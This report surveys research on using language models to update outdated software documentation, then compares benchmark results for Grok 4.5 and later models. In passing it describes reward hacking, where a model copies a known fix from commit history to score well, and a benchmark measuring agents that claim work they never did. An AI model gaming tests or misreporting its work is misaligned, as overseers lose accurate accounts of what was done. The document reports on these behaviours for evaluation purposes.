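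Their system gives a language model different prompts to produce several versions of a comment, and a second model picks the best. Its accuracy was 49% to 117% higher, in relative terms, than that of CUP and HebCup, a rule-based system. Gains that large were possible only because the accuracy of those two systems was low. On average, people rated its comments higher than the programmers' own, but all three systems still did poorly on complex updates.

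Another group took on a simpler task, searching whole documents for names that no longer exist anywhere in the code. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) covers more than 3,000 GitHub projects, most of which had contained at least one such name at some point. In *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023), Tan, Wagner and Treude turned the method into a tool that checks the documentation whenever someone submits a pull request. They had also found outdated names in more than a quarter of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub.

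This check needs no language model, and a person can confirm its findings with a text search. In the invented export example, it would catch the old option name `timeout`, as long as nothing else in the code used that name. It would miss the change in the default limit from 60 to 90 seconds, because no name had disappeared.

### Correcting a passage known to be outdated

The largest of the recent tests uses docstrings, the descriptions that Python programmers put at the top of a function. Pai, Devanbu and Ahmed (2025), in *CoDocBench*, collected 4,573 changes from popular Python projects in which one commit altered both a function and its docstring. For 2,273 of these changes, they gave two open models the old code, the old docstring and the new code, and asked for a new docstring. An answer counted as correct if it was fewer edits away from the developer's new docstring than from the old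 one. Mixtral 8×22B did best, with 1,311 correct answers (58%).

Like a count of shared words, this measure can credit a false statement and mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently, but it gives no credit for returning the old docstring unchanged. Adding the project's name, the file's location and the commit message helped both models a little. Llama 3.1 405B went from 1,001 correct answers to 1,087.

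*Can LLMs Update API Documentation?*, by Lee, Heo and Dearstyne, reports an experiment much closer in size to HighWalk. The paper was on the programme of ICSME (2025), a software maintenance conference. The researchers took 57 updates to the API documentation of five Java projects. API documentation explains how to use a piece of software from other code. Developers had changed a name in the code in 28 cases, removed something in 13 and added something in 16.

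The method has three steps. A program first compares successive versions of the code and records every name that has changed, been added or been removed. It then looks for documentation passages affected by those changes. Finally, a language model receives an affected passage, a description of the change and an instruction to keep the existing sentences as far as possible.

Lee and colleagues scored the results with two measures, both of which run from 0 to 1. The F1 score covers references to code and combines the share of the model's changes that were right with the share of necessary changes it made. METEOR compares the whole passage with the developers' version and allows for synonyms.

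| Text | F1 for code references | METEOR |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.921 | 0.771 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.900 | 0.759 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.797 | 0.675 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.735 | 0.700 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.697 | 0.722 |
| Outdated text, left unchanged | – | 0.676 |

The paper's description of the setup lists GPT-4o mini while its results name GPT-4o, so it isn't certain which of the two came first.

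The METEOR scores look much less impressive next to the last row of the table. DeepSeek's updates were no closer to the developers' text than the outdated passages were. In the WildFly project, the developers had changed so little that the outdated text scored higher than the updates from all five models.

The most common errors depended on the type of change. After a renaming or a removal, the models usually corrected the reference but often deleted other code details that should have stayed. Additions were less predictable, with F1 scores from 0 to 1, because models left out necessary details or pasted in source code that didn't belong. Some models also reworded sentences unrelated to the change.

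Lee and colleagues then sent five suggestions to the projects' developers, who accepted two. The Hibernate team rejected one because it removed an outdated name without describing a replacement. The other two went to the Spring Boot team and were wrong. One of the developers replied, "please be considerate of our time". The program in the first step had misread some source files and reported references as outdated when they weren't. This happened before the language model had written anything, so a better model would not have helped.

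In *Supporting Automated Documentation Updates in Continuous Software Development with Large Language Models*, Birru, Cicchetti and Latifaj (2025) tested their method in an industrial setting. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it scored about 0.86 on "answer relevancy", which measures how well an answer addresses the request. Emotion prompting, which adds an emotional appeal to the instructions, raised the score to 0.94. A relevant answer can still be false, so they measured faithfulness to the source material separately.

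In *DocSync*, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) tried to reduce errors by adding an automated critic, which compares each draft with the code and returns it with comments if something is wrong. With the critic, the average grade a model judge gave a small model's output rose from 3.25 to 3.44 out of 5. The number of docstrings with a perfect first line rose only from 30 to 31 out of 32 (93.8% to 96.9%).

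The outdated text in that test was also artificial. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy made it by cutting each real docstring down to its first sentence, so the model had to restore missing details but never had to correct false ones. The model still made familiar errors, sometimes inventing plausible parameters or return values and sometimes dropping most of a long docstring.

Machine-readable specs can be validated automatically, a safeguard with no equivalent for specs in ordinary English. The system in *Agent4Spec* (2026) revises OpenAPI files, which describe a web service in a standard format, and gives the model the validation reports.

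Most of these experiments used models that were old or small by late 2026, and current ones would probably score higher. But a high score would only show that a model could correct a passage that a person or another program had already found.

### Deciding whether anything needs to change

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?*, tested that missing step on 25,511 pull requests from 714 popular software projects. In 10,702 of them, developers had updated the README, a project's introductory page, along with the code. Three open-weight models had to decide whether each pull request called for a README update and, if it did, identify the paragraphs to change and give a reason. The models did not write the new text.

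The main difficulty is that so few pull requests affect the README. Among 4.4 million in the original collection, only 0.8% changed it. Gao and colleagues therefore calculated how often a model's alerts would be right if one pull request in 100 needed an update:

```text
share of alerts that are right = recall / ( recall + 99 × (1 − specificity) )
```

Recall is the share of necessary updates that the model finds. Specificity is the share of irrelevant pull requests that it correctly ignores. For 10,000 pull requests, 100 of which need an update, their results with the model Qwen3 32B work out roughly as follows:

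| Method | Necessary updates found, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One prompt | 77 | 2,970 | 3% |
| Fixed series of steps | 49 | 1,230 | 4% |
| Steps with feedback | 50 | 130 | 28% |

The single prompt found the most updates, but a maintainer would have had to read about 40 alerts for each useful one.

The best method splits the decision into stages. The model first discards pull requests that look irrelevant from their descriptions, commit messages and file names. If it needs more information about the rest, it retrieves the most relevant parts of the diff. It then picks out paragraphs and explains why they need to change. A final review rejects explanations that are vague or unnecessary, and can also have the model retrieve more or less of the diff. Without the review's check on whether the README is still accurate, recall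 would have been 70% instead of 50%, but only 15% of alerts would have been correct.

Giving a model the whole diff from the start could worsen its results. In the first stage, Gemma 3 27B ignored 84% of irrelevant pull requests when it saw only descriptions, messages and file names. With the full diffs, it ignored only 51%, although it also found more of the necessary updates. Llama 3.3 70B instead flagged fewer pull requests, both relevant and irrelevant, when it saw the full diffs.

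Finding the right place to edit was easier. For the updates it detected, Qwen3 identified 68% of the exact paragraphs that developers had edited and 97% of the top-level sections. The model could hardly have avoided some of the misses. For example, one pull request about logging also added a new group chat to the README, which nobody could have predicted from the code.

Gao and colleagues treated what developers did as the right answer, even though developers sometimes forget to update the README. To see how much this mattered, they ran the system on the full history of 20 projects. It flagged 1,832 pull requests that had no README update. In 425 cases, somebody changed the same section within a month. The researchers read 163 of these and judged that the system had been right in 35 (21.5%), including ten where the README was still out of date.

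The true share of useful alerts is therefore probably above 28%, but by how much is unclear. The researchers checked only alerts where the section had changed soon afterwards, which were more likely than the rest to be right. A maintainer of the reference manager JabRef approved six of eight suggestions, but the researchers had already confirmed four of the eight.

The same maintainer expected two-thirds to three-quarters of a tool's suggestions to be good, though he would accept more bad ones if the tool caught things the team often missed. To reach two-thirds without losing any recall, the best method would have to cut its false alarms from about 130 per 10,000 pull requests to 25. Qwen3 32B dates from 2025 and ran with its reasoning mode off, so a current model may well come closer to that target.

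A detailed spec should also be an easier case than a README, because more code changes affect it. If one commit in four called for an edit, about 93% of the alerts from a model with the same recall and specificity would be correct, though it would still miss half of the necessary updates. The same model can look unusable or excellent depending on the mix of commits in the test, and nobody outside HighWalk knows how many of its 46 commits needed no edit.

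Failing to update documentation can leave developers with many reports of the same fault. The README of youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, gave `youtube-dl -U` as the command for updating it. In February 2023 a change at YouTube broke the program. The developers fixed the fault the next day but didn't publish a new stable release, so the command kept reporting that users' broken version was up to date. Over the next three and a half months, 518 of the project's 670 new issue reports were about this fault.

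Gao and colleagues believe a documentation check on the fix could have caught the problem immediately. This may be too optimistic, because the fix's code would not have shown that no release would follow. In their own analysis, about a third of failures came from missing information, including project knowledge that no diff contains.

### What coding agents do without being asked

AI agents now submit many pull requests, often without being told to check the documentation. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 such pull requests from December 2024 to August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code but no documentation files. The share was 55.2% for new features and 77.5% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

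Some of those changes needed no documentation, as the high figure for refactoring suggests, but the study had no way to identify them. It also had no comparable figures for human programmers, so it doesn't show that agents neglect documentation more than people do. More worryingly, the gaps tended to last. When an agent changed a code file without updating any documentation, a later pull request changed both that file and documentation within 90 days in only 24% of cases, compared with 48% when the first change had included documentation.

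In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) used the same public collection and found that 41.5% of agents' pull requests changed documentation. Their figure is higher partly because they included pull requests that changed only documentation. When a pull request had several commits and changed both code and documentation, agents changed the code first 4.7 times as often as they changed the documentation first.

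They also studied 557 recorded working sessions and found no case in which an agent explicitly used a document to check whether the code was right. Most of the agents' documentation work was on instruction files and notes meant for agents. API references, which are much closer to a technical spec, made up 1.3% of it.

Newer models still don't correct outdated text just because they come across it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 22 bug-fixing tasks in three real projects whose instruction files each contained one outdated line. The agents did the same tasks with the line outdated, corrected or removed, in 732 runs overall.

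One of the outdated lines gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents acted on it in 78 of 80 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made roughly two more tool calls per run than it did when the line was correct, an increase of a third. In 19 of its 40 runs, its first check of the bug fix ran no tests. The agents soon worked around the problem and fixed the bug almost every time, but none repaired the instruction file.

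These models can easily change one line of text, but nobody had asked them to. Mehtiyev and colleagues' results therefore show little about how well agents update documentation. They are still a good reason to make the update a separate task with its own trigger.

### How Red Hat and Popsa do it

Red Hat and Popsa have both built systems that do this. Code-to-Docs, Red Hat's two-command tool, is free, open-source software that runs on GitHub and works with models from several providers. A typical update goes like this:

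1. A programmer opens a pull request, and somebody adds the comment `[review-docs]`.
2. The system extracts the diff. A model compares it with short AI-written summaries of the documentation folders and chooses the folders that may be relevant.
3. The model examines the files in those folders, using stored summaries for the long ones. It posts a list of files that seem to need an update, with reasons and checkboxes.
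4. A person unticks any file that should stay as it is and adds the comment `[update-docs]`, with instructions for the model if necessary.
5. The model drafts the changes, and the system submits them as a new pull request for a person to review.

The summaries cut the running time on large document collections from about 20 minutes to four, but a poor summary could lead the model to skip the right folder. The model's instructions are to be conservative and to prefer a short list to one full of false alarms. Gao and colleagues made a similar choice in their final review, and missed a fifth of all necessary updates as a result.

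People can check the work twice, first in the list and then in the draft, though they may skip the list. They also have to remember to start the process by typing the comment. Red Hat describes documentation as easy to forget when programmers are busy with features and bugs, and they could forget the comment just as easily.

Popsa, a company that makes printed photo books, removed that step. *How we automated our technical documentation with agentic AI* (Cohen, 2026) describes a system that starts whenever an engineer merges code into one of the company's main projects. It sends the list of changed files to a central collection of documents. A configuration file specifies which documents each part of the code can affect, so a change to the iPhone app can't trigger an edit to the rules for the website's code.

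If the change matches one of those rules, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reads the relevant documents and examines the code as it stood at that commit. It is instructed to make "surgical edits", keep accurate content and add nothing speculative. It can propose changes in a pull request, which an engineer approves, corrects or closes. It can also answer `NO_CHANGES_NEEDED`, which ends the process.

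| | Code-to-Docs | Popsa's system |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A person's comment on a pull request | Any merge into a main project |
| Choice of documents | A model chooses, and a person can remove files | Engineers set rules in advance, then a model decides |
| Human review | The list of files and the final text | The final text |
| Errors that reviewers are likely to miss | Files that the model left off the list | Wrong decisions that no change was needed |
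| Published error rate | None | None |

Cohen writes that AI is now "genuinely good" at this work but doesn't say how many of its drafts the engineers accepted, corrected or rejected. Popsa could probably count them from its pull requests. Missed updates would be much harder to count because they produce no pull request. A team could therefore approve nearly every draft while some of its documents went out of date.

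Strapi, which makes software for managing website content, runs a similar process every weeknight. It runs cheaper checks first, so that the most capable model handles only the changes that seem to need it, and a person does the final edit. According to Strapi's account, five to ten pull requests at a time work better than 30, because models lose focus when they have too much to read. The account gives no figures, but the claim fits Gao and colleagues' finding that giving Gemma more of the diff could make its decisions worse.

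Falconer, which sells documentation software, has outlined a benchmark called Docs-bench. Each model uses one Falconer product to write documentation for the same codebase, and another Falconer product scores the documentation for accuracy, coverage and freshness. The July description doesn't identify the codebase or give any scores. The models also write everything from scratch, which Falconer calls "the easy half" of the job.

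### Comparing the experiments with the company accounts

The researchers and the companies largely agree about design. Lee and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, Red Hat and Popsa all separate the search for affected text from the writing, or at least narrow the search before a model writes anything. Lee and colleagues' instructions to keep existing sentences are also very close to Popsa's. Such instructions are justified, because Lee and colleagues' models changed too much even with them. Red Hat and Popsa require a person to approve the final text, as the JabRef maintainer thought any such tool should.

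The results of the experiments can't be compared directly with those of the companies. The experiments have scores, but mostly for older models working on docstrings, API references and READMEs. Popsa's system works on documents about architecture and conventions, and Red Hat's on whatever documentation a project has. The researchers usually judged a model by what developers had done in the past. At Popsa, an engineer who knows the code decides whether a draft is right, which should be a better test, but the company hasn't published the results.

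A fair comparison would require a company to report how many drafts its engineers accepted, corrected and rejected over a few months. Someone would also have to check a large sample of the changes for which the system proposed no edit. At the rates in Gao and colleagues' README study, the system would have missed a needed update in about one in 200 of those changes, so a check of 100 would find no missed updates about 60% of the time.

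## How Grok 4.5 did on other tests, and which models have passed it

SpaceXAI and outside testers have published dozens of scores for Grok 4.5. None of them appears to cover updating documentation, so the closest evidence comes from tests of coding, reading long documents and stating facts correctly. Depending on which scores are selected, Grok 4.5 can look like nearly the best model of July 2026 or a mediocre one.

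### Coding and office work

SpaceXAI used its own harness, Grok Build, to run Grok 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Grok 4.5 scored 83.3%, almost the same as Claude Fable 5 (84.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (83.4%). Artificial Analysis reports 81.6% for Grok 4.5, so the company's figure seems sound.

The gap looks very different on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder version of the test. Artificial Analysis gives Grok 4.5 a score of 10.6%, while SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) gives 57.9% for Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable. The newer model and differences in testing may explain some of those 47 points, but probably not all. Version 2.1 had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models.

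Fable also led by almost 16 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses difficult problems from real software projects. SpaceXAI ran this test with controls against reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the work. For example, a model can look up the known fix in the project's commit history, as Laravel describes in a post on its own tests. A model could do the same in a documentation test if the harness let it read later commits.

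On SWE-Marathon, whose tasks can take hours and millions of tokens, Grok 4.5 came first with 29%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26% and Fable 5 scored 24%.

In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, without the source code. Grok 4.5's versions passed 57.2% of the checks on their behaviour, but no model in SpaceXAI's comparison rebuilt more than 0.5% of the programs perfectly. A grader who checked specs fact by fact could likewise find a respectable average score but almost no documents free of errors.

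Grok 4.5 also ranked near the top in outside tests at launch. It scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, which combines tests from several fields, and placed fourth behind Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). It came third on the firm's Coding Agent Index, where each company's model ran in a separate harness.

Mercor ranked Grok 4.5 second on APEX-SWE, the software engineering test with the wide margin of error. It had the highest score on connecting several services, at 65%, but scored only 37.3% on diagnosing failures. It came seventh on APEX-Agents, which covers long assignments in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting.

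Grok 4.5 completed 34.2% of those assignments, compared with 43.3% for Fable 5. In corporate law it completed 25.4%, although its average score with credit for partial work was 52.2%. Mercor says the model "gets close and doesn't finish". Someone still has to find what is missing from an unfinished contract, much as they would with a half-updated spec.

Grok 4.5's results vary most on Vals AI's tests. It ranks 37th of 45 models on the Vals Index, the firm's overall measure, but second of 35 on SkillsBench, which tests how well agents use packages of written instructions for particular jobs.

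| Test | Tester | Harness | Effort | Grok 4.5's score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SpaceXAI, July | Grok Build | High | 83.3% | 3rd of 4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | SpaceXAI, July | One fixed harness | High | 64.7% | 3rd of 4 |
| SWE-Marathon | SpaceXAI, July | – | High | 29.0% | 1st of 3 |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis, 8 July | – | High | 54 | 4th |
| Coding Agent Index | Artificial Analysis, 8 July | Grok Build | High | 76 | 3rd |
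| APEX-SWE | Mercor, July | – | High | 51.2% | 2nd |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor, July | – | "xHigh" | 34.2% | 7th |
| Vals Index | Vals AI, run in July, ranked later | – | High | 44.72% | 37th of 45 |
| SkillsBench | Vals AI, run in July, ranked later | – | High | 66.03% | 2nd of 35 |

A dash means that the results don't name the harness. Mercor's "xHigh" is probably a labelling mistake, because Grok 4.5's highest setting was "high".

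Grok 4.5's low rank on the Vals Index is partly due to timing. Vals AI evaluated the model on launch day, but its rank changes as newer models join the list. The index covered 41 models at the end of September, according to Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, so a rank out of 45 dates from later and compares Grok 4.5 with models released months after it.

Grok 4.5's results are unusually uneven. Vals AI lists 25 tests for the model, which ranks in the top quarter on seven and the bottom quarter on six. Several of its best places are in rankings of more than 100 models, which probably include many old ones. A model with this record could easily win one small benchmark without being close to the best overall, so HighWalk and the Vals Index don't necessarily contradict each other.

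### Long documents and false statements

To update a long spec, a model has to find every passage that a change affects. Grok 4.5 scored 79.3% on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, according to Artificial Analysis. It scored only 16.1% on a medical test of the same ability and 18.8% on GDP.pdf, which covers professional documents. GDP.pdf uses "all-pass" scoring, which presumably means that one fault makes the whole answer fail.

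These three scores are hard to compare because the tests differ in difficulty and subject, but they do suggest that Grok 4.5's large context window doesn't guarantee careful reading. The window is half the size of the million-token window in its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

SWE-Atlas-QnA, in which a model explores a codebase to answer questions about it, is the closest match to the code-reading half of the job. Grok 4.5 came first in SpaceXAI's comparison with 84%, followed by Fable 5 with 83%, Opus 4.8 with 82% and GPT-5.5 with 81%. With gaps that small, all four look about equally good at this task.

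SpaceXAI and Artificial Analysis report very different hallucination rates for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI reports a rate of 0.98% for single answers to factual queries, compared with 1.14% for GPT-5.5 and 3.35% for Opus 4.8. On Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, Grok 4.5's rate was 54%, up from 25% for Grok 4.3.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. SpaceXAI's rate appears to cover all of the model's answers. Artificial Analysis looks only at the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. For every 100 questions, Artificial Analysis' figures work out roughly as follows:

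| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 |

Grok 4.5 knew more than its predecessor, but it also gave more wrong answers because it declined far less often.

This matters less for documentation than for general knowledge, since the diff and the old spec contain most of the necessary facts. But they can leave something out. A diff may show that a time limit rose from 60 to 90 seconds but not why, and a model that rarely admits ignorance may invent a reason.

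Grok 4.5 had a more reassuring result on FalseClaimBench, SpaceXAI's internal test of whether an agent claims to have done work that it never did. It scored 84%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 65% and Opus 4.8 at 59%. A team updating documentation would want to know whether an agent had edited every page it listed. But SpaceXAI wrote and ran this test itself, and its comparison leaves out Fable 5.

### Cost per task

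Grok 4.5 was cheap to run at launch. It cost $0.31 per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with $0.99 for GPT-5.5, $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $2.75 for Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). GPT-5.6 Luna cost less, at $0.21, but scored three points lower than Grok 4.5.

Grok 4.5's cost was low because it used few tokens and each token was cheap. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 wrote an average of 15,954 tokens per task on SWE-Bench Pro, while Opus 4.8 wrote 67,020. Opus was running at maximum effort, so a lower setting would probably have narrowed the gap.

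Tasks in which an agent explores a codebase cost much more. On the Coding Agent Index, Grok 4.5 used 1.9 million tokens per task, which cost about $2.50, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5. The earlier estimate of 23 cents for updating a spec was based on the model reading 100,000 tokens once. An agent that searches the code, like the one at Popsa, rereads much of its material at each step and could easily cost ten times as much.

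### Tests with web frameworks

Three sets of tests involve Laravel or Ruby on Rails, a similar framework for the language Ruby. The software is close to what HighWalk used, but the models mostly write or repair code, so the tests are only indirect evidence about updating documentation.

AkitaOnRails, the developer whose regraded scores appeared earlier, gives every model the same instructions for building a chat application in Rails. He marks each result by hand out of 100, and a second judge grades it without knowing which model wrote it. Grok 4.5 scored 87 in July, tied for eighth among 39 models, up from 72 for Grok 4.3 and 25 for Grok 4.20. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 got the same score for about $1, while Grok 4.5 cost about $5.10.

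The main fault in Grok 4.5's application was that it sent every new user message twice to the AI model behind the chat. The program added each message to the conversation history, then sent both the history and the message. Grok 4.5 had written 28 tests for its own code, and they all passed despite the fault because the relevant test used a history that didn't yet contain the new message.

Only the blind review caught the error. Writing a spec for this application also requires tracing the same steps in the right order, so a model that misunderstood them while coding might well describe them wrongly too.

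Laravel's Boost Benchmarks are closer to HighWalk's subject because they test knowledge of the same framework. Their 17 programming tasks range from adding a web page to building a login through GitHub. In each task, an agent adds a feature to a nearly empty Laravel application. The test system then runs checks that the agent didn't have while working. Some test whether the feature works, and others look for leftover debugging code and breaches of Laravel's conventions.

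In the earlier round, Laravel tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI, with and without the documentation that its Boost toolkit supplies. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 did best, each completing 16 of the 17 tasks with Boost. GPT-5.3 Codex completed 15 without it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, completed six tasks without Boost and nine with it.

Boost made the most difference on complex tasks where a programmer would normally look something up. This is some of the best evidence that documentation helps coding agents, at least when it is correct. But results varied from run to run. When Laravel repeated some of the tests with the same instructions and setup, GPT-5.3 Codex passed four tasks, almost a quarter of the benchmark, that it had just failed.

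By July 2026, the leading models scored at or near 100%, and Laravel had turned to the remaining differences between them, which were cost and style. Costs differed because some models used ten or even a hundred times as many tokens as others for nearly the same result.

An agent can write code that passes every test but ignores the tools Laravel provides, for example by checking a form's contents with its own code instead of the framework's standard method. Laravel plans to have a model grade such choices against a guide covering 19 kinds of convention. The guide's first rule is to match the existing code, even if another pattern seems better. A similar rule would work well for documentation, because a correct new sentence can still confuse readers if it uses a different term from the rest of the spec.

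There is no published Boost score for Grok 4.5. The earlier round included no Grok models, and Laravel's later post lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by "and the rest".

The Rails benchmark Agents on Rails includes Grok 4.6 but not Grok 4.5. In August, Grok 4.6 completed 52 of 63 runs at a total cost of $49. Claude Opus 5 led with 58, followed by Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 with 57 each. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 53, and Opus 4.8 completed 50. All the models ran at their default effort.

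Kryukov and Petrov advise readers to allow for about five points of noise in either direction. Grok 4.6 was 9.5 points behind Opus 5, which is probably a real difference, but its rank relative to Sol and Opus 4.8 could easily change in another round.

They also noticed that models failed in different ways. Fable 5 changed the files that needed fixing in only a quarter of its failed runs. When the GPT-5.6 models failed, they had usually found the right files but repaired them incorrectly. These observations rest on very few failures, but the same distinction matters for documentation. A reviewer should search for missed passages if a model tends to overlook them, but it makes more sense to check the edits themselves if the model tends to get those wrong.

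### Newer Grok models and the current leaders

Grok 4.5 dropped from fourth place on the Intelligence Index within two days, when GPT-5.6 Sol entered with 59 and GPT-5.6 Terra with 55. Kimi K3 followed on 16 July with 57, which left Grok 4.5 in about seventh place. HighWalk's July result could be from before or after these three models arrived.

Grok 4.6 replaced Grok 4.5 as SpaceXAI's best model on 12 August. According to Hall's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026), the company said it was on a par with GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Scores that Artificial Analysis (2026) published the same day largely supported the claim. Grok 4.6 scored 61, the same as Sol, one point below Fable 5 and two below Claude Opus 5.

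Its token prices matched Grok 4.5's, but its average cost per index task was $0.84 instead of $0.31. The two figures are hard to compare directly because Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between. However, Kimi K3's cost fell from $0.94 to $0.84 over the same period, so the new tests were probably not much more expensive to run. Most of Grok's increase probably came from using more tokens per task.

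Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September, again at the same token prices. SpaceXAI built it on a larger base model and describes it as better at checking its work and handling long contexts, both of which would help with documentation. The coding results improved quickly over these three versions:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 53.0% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10.6% | 20.3% | 38.0% |

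Grok 4.5's Terminal-Bench score comes from Artificial Analysis, and the rest come from SpaceXAI. All are at high effort except Grok 4.7's Terminal-Bench score, which is at "xHigh", a new top setting.

On 6 October, Grok 4.7 ranked sixth in Vals AI's list of the best model from each company, with 54.95%. That was ten points more than Grok 4.5 but 14 fewer than the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon cost $15.68 per test, compared with $2.46 for Grok 4.5.

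These changes are hard to follow through index scores because the tests keep changing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' index in July, 61 in August and 47 in September. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in the September version with 53, and that Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable. Grok 4.5 had scored higher than 53 in July.

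Artificial Analysis (2026) released another version of its index on 27 October. It removed AA-LCR, the long-document test on which Grok 4.5 had done well, and added a private coding test of whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change. For the first time, tests with private questions or answers made up most of the index. This should reduce contamination, but the new scores can't be compared with those from July.

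Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Weeks earlier, on a different test, Vals AI had ranked Argon first of the three, Opus 5.5 second and Astra third.

The leaders changed again in November. Claude Fable 5.2 is now first on the Intelligence Index with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on its release with a score of about 62. Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 and Opus 5.5 had 59. A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher than Carbon. Artificial Analysis now marks Grok 4.5 as deprecated and suggests a newer Grok model.

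Fable 5.2 is much too expensive for some routine work. At maximum effort, it costs $26.54 and takes about 44 minutes per index task. Its token prices are less extreme, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. Updating the spec in the earlier example would cost $1 with either model.

The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol would do the same job for 25 cents, two cents more than Grok 4.5, and it scores 57 on the current index, so it is an obvious candidate for a team that first considered Grok 4.5 because of its price. Grok 4.7 would cost 23 cents if it wrote no more tokens than its predecessor.

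Overall rankings can also hide a model's weakness at the work a team needs done. The *GDPx* benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including software engineering, chip design and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it "bad" at software engineering, the field on the list closest to updating technical specs.
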